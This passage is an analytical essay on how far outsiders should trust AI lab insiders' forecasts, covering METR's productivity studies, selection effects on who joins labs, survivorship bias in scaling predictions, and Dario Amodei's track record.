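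Disagreement like this puts a rough limit on how decisive the private evidence can be. Suppose one employee gives a claim a 10% probability and another gives it 60%, and both then see results with a likelihood ratio of 100 in its favor. They should end up at 92% and 99%. If the ratio is only 4, they should end up at 31% and 86%. So when people who have seen the same results remain far apart, either the results are not very decisive or some of them are misreading the results. An outsider who can't tell who is misreading them shouldn't update as if the evidence were overwhelming.

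This limit applies less clearly to the split Mills described. Two people can agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stop training because they accept different levels of risk. They may also have seen different things, since colleagues don't always have access to the same information.

Insiders and outsiders agree more about the present pace. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Insiders therefore seem to deserve more deference on how fast their models are improving than on where the improvement will lead.

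### Reasons nobody else can check

An insider may say that outsiders would agree with her if they could see what she has seen. She could say this whether her evidence was excellent or poor, so the claim alone should hardly change anyone's mind.

Having a third party look at the evidence helps, especially as METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. But readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of what persuaded METR, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

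The reason may well be genuine, but a company with weak evidence could give the same one. Readers can at least rely on METR's description of the removed evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so it would be a mistake to assume that the blacked-out passages contain proof.

### Does using AI make people good judges of it?

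The best evidence on this comes from a trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected tasks to take 24% less time with AI, and afterwards they thought the tasks had taken 20% less, but they had taken 19% more.

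The developers did predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. They apparently knew where AI was more useful and where it was less so, but not whether it saved them time overall. This makes sense, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Ruth hasn't seen that either, so she may be right that the agents have improved enormously and still be wrong about how much faster they make her.

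The slowdown itself is now out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers. AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

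The developers' belief that AI makes them faster has probably become true, but that doesn't mean they have become better at judging whether it does. If people are about as likely to say that AI speeds them up when it doesn't as when it does, their saying so has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even in years when they are right.

Later self-reports give more reason for caution. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of the increase in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but says they may have overcorrected. Few of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may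 be unrepresentative.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose AI does half the work of building a better model 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. The whole job then goes only 1.8 times as fast. So the staff could be roughly right about their own productivity even though METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has only about doubled.

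METR has since tried a design in which everyone works with AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study covered only one task, but it supports the insiders' impression that newer models help researchers considerably more than older ones did.

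### Testing the exposure story

If exposure explains what insiders believe, people's views should change after they gain access. Insiders should also beat outsiders by the widest margin on questions about the next few months, because with a head start of a few months they would already know much of what outsiders will learn in that time.

There is some evidence that people change their views after gaining access to a lab. METR's team is the clearest case, if thezvi is right about what they had expected. But the team might have changed its mind anyway, because Anthropic was publishing estimates of its own speed-up during the same months. Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies, which suggests that even they had expected less. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at labs began to shift in June, partly because of what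 they saw in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that this is a personal observation and has not been independently established.

A proper test would record people's forecasts when they accept a job at a lab and again a year later, and compare them with the forecasts of similar people who stayed outside. None of these sources reports such a test. METR has said it would be valuable to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies, which would at least show how their staff's answers differ from other people's.

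The evidence on short-range questions is even thinner. Before the results of the 2025 trial were known, Becker and colleagues asked 54 machine-learning experts, some from frontier labs, to predict its outcome, and offered them money for accuracy. On average, the experts predicted that AI would reduce the developers' time by 38%, and 34 economists predicted 39%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, though at least one economist did. Machine-learning expertise apparently didn't help, but the published averages don't separate lab staff from academics, so they don't show how insiders did.

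Todd's comparison is more favourable to insiders: company leaders forecast better than superforecasters over 18 months. It can't show whether the leaders' advantage shrinks on longer-range questions, because nobody can yet score their forecasts for 2030.

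## Does it matter that people who expected rapid progress chose to join the labs?

Ruth expected human-level AI by about 2030 before she joined a lab. If most of her colleagues arrived with similar views, a lab could be full of people who expect AI soon even though none of them had learned anything there. This selection effect is a reason to be careful with statements about what "the labs" think. It has surprisingly little bearing on how much to trust any one member of staff, although people who raise it usually mean it as a reason to trust lab staff less.

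### A classroom of good readers

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober explained the difference with the example of a school that admits only children who already read well. The admissions rule explains why every pupil in the classroom reads well, but not why any particular pupil does. Each pupil reads well because somebody taught her, and she would read just as well if the school had rejected her.

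In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober concluded that natural selection doesn't explain why an individual organism has the traits it has. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson 2015) states the claim more carefully. Natural selection may explain why an organism with some trait exists instead of a different organism without it, but not why this particular organism has the trait instead of lacking it. Sober reasoned that if nature had selected differently, this organism would never have existed. Other philosophers have disputed this since the 1980s, and Helgeson argues that neither side can make its case without saying what would make an organism in an imagined history the same individual as one in ours.

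That difficulty doesn't arise for labs, because Ruth existed before she applied. If the lab had rejected her, she would have worked somewhere else and still expected AI around 2030, for the same reasons. The hiring process explains why the lab employs someone with that view instead of someone who expected 2050, but not why Ruth held it, and it didn't make her reasons any better or worse.

Ruth expected rapid progress before she joined a lab, which protects her from some other criticisms. Suppose her friend has always expected human-level AI in 2050. Ruth now expects it in 2028, but she already expected it in 2030 before she applied, so 20 of the 22 years between their dates can't be explained by her shares or by anything she has seen at work. Whether she was right to differ by those 20 years depends on how good her reasoning was as a student.

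### What selection does to an average

Outsiders often hear insiders' views reported for the group as a whole, such as that people at the labs expect human-level AI within ten years or so. Selection can badly distort a figure like that without affecting any member's reasons for their view.

Suppose each person in a large pool of potential lab employees estimates how many years remain until human-level AI. Their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two-thirds of them come within 5 years of the truth. Everyone whose estimate is under 15 years joins a lab, and nobody else does.

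If the true figure is 20 years, the only people who join are those whose estimates are at least 5 years too early. They make up 16% of the pool, and their average estimate is 12.4 years. If the true figure is 12 years, 73% join, and their average estimate is 9.7 years. An 8-year difference in the true figure therefore changes the insiders' average by less than 3 years.

Statisticians call the joiners' estimates a truncated normal distribution, meaning a bell curve with everything on one side of a cut-off removed. Its average is:

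average of those who join = T − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (c − T) / σ

T is the truth, σ is the standard deviation of the errors (5 years), c is the cut-off (15 years), and a is (c − T)/σ. Φ(a) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a, which is also the share of the pool who join, and φ(a) is the height of the curve at a. When T is 20, a is −1, φ(a) is 0.242 and Φ(a) is 0.159. Dividing φ(a) by Φ(a) gives 1.525, and multiplying that by σ shows that the joiners' average falls 7.6 years short of the truth. When T is 12, a is 0.6 and the shortfall is only 2.3 years.

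| True number of years | Share who join | Insiders' average | Outsiders' average | Standard deviation among insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 13.6 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 16% | 12.4 | 21.4 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 73% | 9.7 | 18.1 | 3.6 |

In this model, you learn far more from how many people joined than from what they say. If human-level AI were 30 years away, only about one person in 740 would have joined, but those who did would still report an average of 13.6 years.

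The gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates is a poor guide to who is right. It is 9.0 years when the true answer is 20 years and 8.4 when it is 12, but insiders are much further from the truth in the first case and outsiders are in the second, because the people who stayed outside are those whose estimates were too late. Agreement among insiders is no better a guide, since their estimates are closest together when they are most wrong.

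The model has a fixed bar and unlimited jobs, which doesn't fully match real labs. If the labs instead hired the 16% of the pool with the earliest estimates, an outsider could learn nothing about the true figure from the share who joined. The insiders' average would always be 7.6 years too early, so it would be 12.4 if the true figure were 20 and 4.4 if it were 12. An outsider who knew the size of this error could add 7.6 years to correct it. Real hiring is probably somewhere in between, since people do ask themselves whether AI is close enough to build a career on, and companies do have a limited number of jobs.

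People also join labs for reasons unrelated to timelines, such as the salary or the city. Suppose these reasons vary as much from person to person as the estimates do and count equally in the decision to join. The insiders' average is then 15.4 years when the truth is 20 and 10.1 when it is 12, so it moves by more than 5 years instead of less than 3. Selection therefore distorts the sample less when staff joined for the money than when they joined because they expected rapid progress, though the money may distort their views in other ways. Companies also tend to favour people whose earlier bets on scaling succeeded, which could make their staff better forecasters than the rest of the pool.

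The correction applies to what people thought when they joined, and they may have learned a lot since. If the truth is 20 years and new evidence has halved every insider's error, their average is now 16.2 years, and adding 7.6 years would overshoot. So the case for a large correction is strongest for recent recruits and weaker for people who have watched the technology for years and changed their minds when it surprised them.

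### How the estimate reached you

Selection can matter a great deal or not at all for the same person's forecast, depending on how you came to hear it.

Suppose an outsider knows how the pool in the model works, and thinks the truth is either 12 years or 20, with equal probability. She happens to meet someone from the pool, who tells her he expects human-level AI in 11 years and later mentions that he works at a lab. His estimate is off by 1 year if the truth is 12 and by 9 years if it is 20, so he is about five times as likely to give that estimate if the truth is 12. Her probability for 12 years should therefore rise from 50% to 83%. Learning where he works shouldn't change that figure, because everyone with an estimate of 11 joins a lab, whatever the truth is.

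Suppose she phones a lab instead, and the same man picks up and says 11. This time she was bound to hear a number below 15. To allow for that, she divides the probability of hearing 11 by the share of the pool who join, which is 73% if the truth is 12 and 16% if it is 20. The likelihood ratio falls from about 5 to about 1.1, and her probability that the truth is 12 rises only to 52%.

If he had said 14, her probability that the truth is 12 should have fallen to 29%, even though 14 is closer to 12 than to 20. This is because insiders' answers cluster just under the cut-off when the truth is 20, while many are much lower when it is 12. An answer of 5 would have put her probability at 88%, so even an outsider who asks only people at labs can learn something from an insider whose forecast is early compared with other insiders' forecasts.

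Ruth's friend, like the wedding guest, doesn't need to correct for selection, because she has known Ruth since they were students and would have heard her forecast whether or not Ruth had joined a lab. Someone who reads Ruth's forecast in a magazine feature about lab staff does need to correct for it. So does anyone who reads about Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, because newspapers report it largely because of his job, and he might not have that job if he had expected AGI in 2060. But a reader who has made this correction shouldn't discount the forecast again for being so much earlier than everyone else's.

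Insiders and their critics may keep repeating the same argument about selection because each is talking about their own evidence. An insider who says "I'd have believed this anyway" is right that selection doesn't affect her reasons. A critic who answers "but I'd never have heard from you otherwise" is also right, because selection affects which views reach him.

### Choosing what you overrate

A 15-year cut-off is a crude model of how people choose careers. People compare several options and take the one that looks best, and Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that this is enough to make them overoptimistic on average. In his model, people start with different beliefs about how likely each action is to succeed, and each person picks the one he thinks has the best chance. He is then more likely to have overestimated that action's chances than to have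 underestimated them.

For example, suppose graduates can go into AI, fusion power or gene therapy, and each field has a 50% chance of a breakthrough within ten years. Each graduate's estimate for each field is 60% or 40%, at random, and she enters the field with the highest estimate. She enters a field she has underrated only if she has underrated all three, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times she overrates it, so graduates give their own field a 57.5% chance on average, even though none of them has been careless or engaged in wishful thinking.

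The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for a similar case, in which someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates of equally good options. On average, the chosen option looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations when there are 3 options and by about 2 when there are 30.

This is consistent with Sober, even though Ruth's choice of AI suggests that she probably overrated it. That inference is fair if her friend knows only that she chose AI, but once the friend knows her estimate, the choice adds no information. A classmate who also gave AI a 60% chance, but became a doctor to please his parents, overrated AI by as much as Ruth did. Both estimates need the same correction because they are noisy, whether or not anyone acted on them.

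Van den Steen's result is about chances of success, so it applies most directly to insiders' confidence in their own company's approach. An OpenAI researcher who picked OpenAI over its rivals has probably overrated its chance of having an automated researcher by March 2028, even if she is right about how fast the field is moving. Van den Steen also showed that the same mechanism makes people overestimate how precise their estimates are. An outsider who adjusts an insider's date for selection might therefore also want to widen the range around it.

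### Two decades between neighbours

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts, a project that studies predictions about AI, applies this kind of reasoning to real forecasts. It argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. Experts should then give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed.

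AI Impacts looked for this selection effect in a collection of predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The median researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The predictions date from a time when AGI was a small specialism and there were no language models like today's. The sample is also small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

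AI Impacts admits that expertise could explain the gap, because AGI researchers may have known more about AGI. It adds that if they did, it would be worth finding out what they knew. The futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, and presumably had no special technical knowledge. This is weak evidence against the expertise explanation, since there were only six futurists.

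Selection alone could have produced a gap of that size, although that doesn't mean it did. In the truncated model, if between 16% and 50% of the pool join, the gap between insiders and outsiders is 1.6 to 1.8 times the standard deviation of people's errors. A 20-year gap would require a standard deviation of 11 to 12.5 years, which is plausible for a question on which informed people still disagree by decades.

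AI Impacts treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection, since other things, such as wishful thinking, probably push the same way. But it allows that expertise could push either way, and if expertise makes people more cautious, the bias could be larger than the gap. Suppose selection brings in people whose dates are 25 years too early, and five years of failed experiments then teach them to add 5 years. The remaining gap would be 20 years, which understates the selection effect by 5.

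Sorting people into groups doesn't by itself bias the average forecast, as AI Impacts points out. In the model, insiders and outsiders together still average exactly 20 years when the truth is 20. Bias arises when one group makes more than its share of the predictions. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers. The argument applies only to the extent that forecasts rest on personal judgement. An explicit method that others can check leaves less room for the optimism that brought someone into the field, though forecasters still have to choose the method and its inputs.

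### What newer surveys add

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared their beliefs by occupation. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The survey defined AGI as AI that does science, technology, engineering and mathematics research better than the best human scientists. The table gives average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

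| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

In Field's survey, people in industry answered much as academics did, and were if anything slightly more doubtful that existing methods could produce AGI. Safety researchers were the group that answered differently. So working on AI for a company doesn't seem to go with short timelines in general, and whatever sets lab staff apart is probably more specific to the labs. But "industry" meant any engineer or researcher who works on AI commercially, and Field didn't report lab staff separately.

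The groups are also tiny. Judging by the published averages, they included about 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, through which Field also ran the survey.

Field thinks lack of familiarity explains some of the scepticism. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Expertise could explain this difference, but so could selection. People who already worry about controlling AI are more likely to read about how to do it, and people who dismiss the risk are unlikely to make a career of preventing it.

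The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, two of them about AI specifically, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided AGI and existential risk. The readings made no statistically significant difference to participants' beliefs. If hearing the case were enough to turn a sceptic into a safety researcher, you would expect the warnings to shift beliefs somewhat. But participants read for about five minutes, compared with the years safety researchers have spent on the subject, so this is only slight evidence for selection.

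Selection could bias lab staff's claims about danger in either direction. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might join a lab's safety team for that reason, or refuse to work at any lab. A company's safety team could then be more worried than the pool it was hired from, while its other engineers are less worried. It would be a mistake to apply a correction for timelines to claims about risk without checking which group the speaker belongs to.

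An expected selection bias doesn't always show up in the results. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Only 2 of them worked in industry, and Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably overrepresented people who find such systems likely or important. The median participant gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. The median was also 2050 in a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, and among the American public. The questions weren't identical, so the match may be partly luck. But it illustrates why a plausible story about who answered a survey shouldn't replace a comparison with people who weren't selected that way.

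### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are far more often theists than other philosophers are, and they know the arguments about God's existence better. If specialists deserved deference simply for being specialists, an atheist who works on logic or ethics should be troubled that most of them are theists. She will probably answer that people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject.

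Her answer is reasonable. It shows that counting specialists is a bad way to find out how studying the arguments affects people's beliefs, though not that the specialists are wrong. A better way is to look at who changes their mind. Suppose 100 theists and 10 atheists enter the field, and over the next decade 20 of the theists lose their faith while 1 atheist finds it. Theists still outnumber atheists by 81 to 29, but they have changed their minds at twice the rate of atheists, and the changes, rather than the totals, might reflect the strength of the arguments.

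Comparing lab staff's forecasts before and after they join would help show whether evidence inside the labs changes their views, but the comparison would have to include people who leave. If sceptics who stay sceptical get bored and quit, a survey of the remaining staff would make that evidence look more persuasive than it is.

Lab staff have one advantage over philosophers of religion, which is that they can test their expectations against a new model every few months. An engineer who expected too much of the next system finds out fairly soon. This should gradually correct mistakes that selection introduced, at least for short-range forecasts.

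### Selection of arguments

Everything so far concerns which people join a group or get a hearing. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, worries more about which arguments get developed. He argues against very high estimates of existential risk, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He notes that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments.

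One of his fellow forecasters compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks it is obviously wrong will go and do something else rather than spend years refuting it. The people who stay develop their arguments and write up answers to the common objections, and soon they sincerely feel that their opponents haven't done the reading. A newcomer who weighs both sides fairly will find one side much better prepared. If the people who left had spent years working on their objections, those objections might be much stronger.

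An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a claim and ten equally good ones against it, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who started at 50% and knew all twenty would stay there. If the believers have found nine of their arguments and the sceptics only three of theirs, a careful reader who starts at 50% and finds all twelve sound will end up at 92%.

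Sober's defence doesn't apply to this kind of selection. The admissions rule didn't teach any pupil to read, but a lopsided supply of arguments does change what people believe, even people who weren't already inclined towards the favoured view. Ruth's reasons as a student came from what had been written about scaling by then, so even if she tells her friend everything she knows, she can't pass on arguments that nobody has made.

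Sempere also describes a tactic that would work whether or not the view was true. Some proponents say that each newcomer has a peculiar reason for rejecting their account of AI doom, and that they can persuade each one by answering that objection. The proponent wins every conversation because she brings all her arguments against a single objection. To find out whether she is right, someone would have to weigh all the objections together against her whole case.

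Selection of arguments, like selection of people, doesn't show that a view is false. Sempere's colleague points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up a large stock of replies to creationists. Sempere himself put the chance of doom at around 10%, so he wasn't dismissing the risk. But the argument does undermine the claim that the merits must favour one side because its case looks stronger to anyone who examines it.

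Sempere's comparison probably applies less to timelines than to doom. People who think AI risk is absurd can ignore it, but people who think AI progress is overrated can write about that for a large audience, as Naam does, or measure the progress. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed experienced developers down in early 2025, and they did the study for METR, an organisation that exists largely because its staff take AI risk seriously. More people have worked on the sceptics' side of the timelines debate than the comparison suggests, and some of that side's best evidence has come from people who weren't sceptics.

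## Does having been right about scaling earn trust in new forecasts?

Some of the people who now run AI labs expected scaling to work when most researchers doubted it, and they run labs partly because they were right. They can point to this when critics call them enthusiasts who hired other enthusiasts, and outsiders should count it in their favour. But one early success is weaker evidence of good judgement than people tend to think, and it supports some of their current forecasts much better than others.

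### Who expected what

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is probably the best-known early believer in scaling. In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that he and his future co-founders saw at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 that models got better at all kinds of tasks when the team used more computing power and data. A model then cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and the team forecast that the trend would hold at $100 million, $1 billion or $10 billion. Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this, while many other people inside and outside the company didn't.

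In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei traced the idea of scaling to a document he had written called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever new techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, the amount and variety of data, and the length of training. Other researchers were then working on robotics, on systems that played games, or on reasoning as a separate problem. Amodei says he gave scaling about a 50% chance when he first saw it work, in 2019.

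That was still a good forecast if his colleagues were much more doubtful. If they had said 5% (an invented figure), he would have assigned ten times their probability to what happened.

These are Amodei's own recollections, though, made after events had proved him right. He dates the document to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out, and that was in June 2018. The slip is small, but it is a reason to prefer statements published at the time.

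The blog Astral Codex Ten has collected some early statements about AI by insiders. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Both men evidently took very powerful AI seriously early on. But neither man predicted in these statements that bigger language models would be the way to get there, so the statements aren't evidence that they were right about scaling.

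The sceptics' expectations are just as hard to establish. Gwern looked back at them in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. Many people had expected diminishing returns from such an increase, and Gwern admits to being surprised too when the gains continued. This account is a useful description of the mood, but it can't be scored, because a fair comparison between believers and doubters would need the probability each of them gave to a particular result by a particular date.

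Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021, before he worked at a lab, he published a year-by-year account of how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said in 2025 that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the previous four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, when most of the events he described were still in the future, so something other than his results must have impressed the company.

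Only people who believed in scaling early deserve credit for being right about it. Ruth joined her lab in 2023, three years after GPT-3 came out, when anyone could see that scaling had worked. Working in the same industry as Amodei doesn't earn her credit for his record.

### How much one success is worth

The obvious objection is survivorship bias. Whichever approach to AI had succeeded, some of its early backers would now be famous for their foresight. If robotics had produced today's AI, other people would be running the labs, and they could tell an equally good story about how nobody had believed them.

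Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold forecast. Fifty of them are skilled, and their forecasts come true 60% of the time. The other 950 are right 10% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Then 30 skilled people and 95 unskilled people succeed, so someone chosen at random from those 125 has a 24% chance of being skilled. That is almost five times the 5% chance for someone chosen from all 1,000, but about three-quarters of the people who succeeded were lucky.

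If everyone makes a second, independent forecast, 18 of the skilled people and about 9.5 of the others get both right. The chance that someone with two correct forecasts is skilled then rises to 65%. Each correct forecast has a likelihood ratio of 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1), so the odds of skill go from 1:19 to 6:19 after the first and 36:19 after the second.

| What the outsider knows | Chance that the forecaster is skilled | Chance that the next, unrelated bold forecast is right |
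|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 12.5% |
| One success in one attempt | 24% | 22% |
| Two independent successes in two attempts | 65% | 43% |
| Three independent successes in three attempts | 92% | 56% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 7% | 14% |

In this example, someone who has made one bold forecast and got it right will probably get the next one wrong. Much depends on how rare skill is. If 20% of the forecasters were skilled instead of 5%, a single success would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 60%.

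The 24% is the proportion of skilled people among the winners, so it already accounts for outsiders hearing mostly from winners. An outsider who has worked it out shouldn't discount further for survivorship unless the winner also made other bold forecasts that she never heard about, as in the table's last row. An unskilled person who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one right, so having done so is very weak evidence of skill.

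In some circumstances, a spectacular success should lower our opinion of a forecaster. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found this in a formal model, and data from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts in the Wall Street Journal were consistent with it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to what they see are more likely to predict extreme events, so they are also more likely to have predicted the ones that happen.

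Suppose a breakthrough occurs in one year out of ten. A reckless forecaster predicts one every year, so he is right about a breakthrough in 10% of years. A careful forecaster predicts one in only 5% of years and is right 60% of those times, or in 3% of all years. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted this year's breakthrough has only a 23% chance of being the careful type, even though the careful type's next prediction deserves much more trust.

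Amodei's 50% estimate in 2019 doesn't look reckless, but Elon Musk, who runs xAI, is closer to a reckless forecaster. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and if it didn't, then "next year for sure". If he keeps making this prediction, he may eventually be right, but that shouldn't count as evidence that he forecasts well.

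### Several forecasts that rest on one belief

Amodei can claim more than one success. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 people like him had expected that within five years models would bring in billions of dollars, help with coding and talk like human beings, and all of this happened. If these successes were independent, they would be very strong evidence of skill.

The insider derived all his forecasts from the expectation that models would keep improving with scale, so the forecasts weren't independent. Once models did keep improving, the other forecasts were likely to come true, whoever made them. Suppose a skilled forecaster who is right about scaling has a 90% chance of also being right about coding, while an unskilled one who guessed right about scaling has an 80% chance. Being right about coding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. This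 raises the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 24% to 26%, compared with 65% if the forecasts had been independent.

Amodei presents his newer forecasts as further consequences of the same belief. In March 2025, he said that the trends and arguments behind the earlier predictions also implied models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, across many fields, within two to four years. He was 70 or 80% confident of this. In 2026, he said he still held his 2017 hypothesis. This consistency counts in his favor, because he hasn't invented a new theory after each result, but it also means that his record is close to one big success repeated at larger scales.

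The scaling trend has held from $1,000 models to billion-dollar ones. That is strong evidence for the trend, which deserves more confidence than it did in 2019. But outsiders can see this evidence for themselves, so they can believe in the trend without deferring to anyone. They need to defer to Amodei only on claims that also depend on his judgement, such as how soon scaling will lead to a model that can replace a scientist.

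People who were right about computing power disagree on that. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Amodei compares with his own document, argued that general methods that use more computation win in the long run. Yet Sutton now doubts that large language models are the right thing to scale. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when it built GPT-3, thinks AI that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. Taylor quotes both men. An outsider who decided to trust whoever was right about scaling would still have to choose which of them to believe.

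### What carries over to other questions

Having been right about scaling is most relevant to forecasts of what the next models will be able to do, because those forecasts depend on the same process and can be checked soon. It is less relevant to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which also depend on how much improvement AGI requires and whether money, chips and data last long enough to provide it.

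Amodei said in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is impressive for a forecast made in 2017 or 2019, but for a forecast that AGI is two years away, it amounts to half or all of the predicted time. He also said that he might not have predicted the particular direction of progress in coding, and that he was most surprised by how few people recognised how close the goal was.

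Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest to analyse a survey that tests this kind of transfer on a larger group. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast what would happen by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two difficult tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

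The same people forecast AI's economic and social effects much less accurately than its test scores, even over one year. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. The economic forecasts were too low, which matters when people cite this result against the labs.

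Survey respondents also estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who said 2030 or earlier forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who gave later dates. Two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Someone who thinks tests are a poor guide to real work can predict rapid progress on them and still expect AGI in 2060. We therefore can't judge which of the two is right by how well they predict next year's scores.

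The most relevant evidence on extinction forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions now have answers. The correlations between accuracy on those 38 and worry about long-term risks were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, these results give an outsider no reason to infer that someone who was right about scaling is probably right about extinction, or to dismiss the risk because superforecasters do.

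### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his most famous short-range forecast in the same March 2025 interview. He described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code", though people would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

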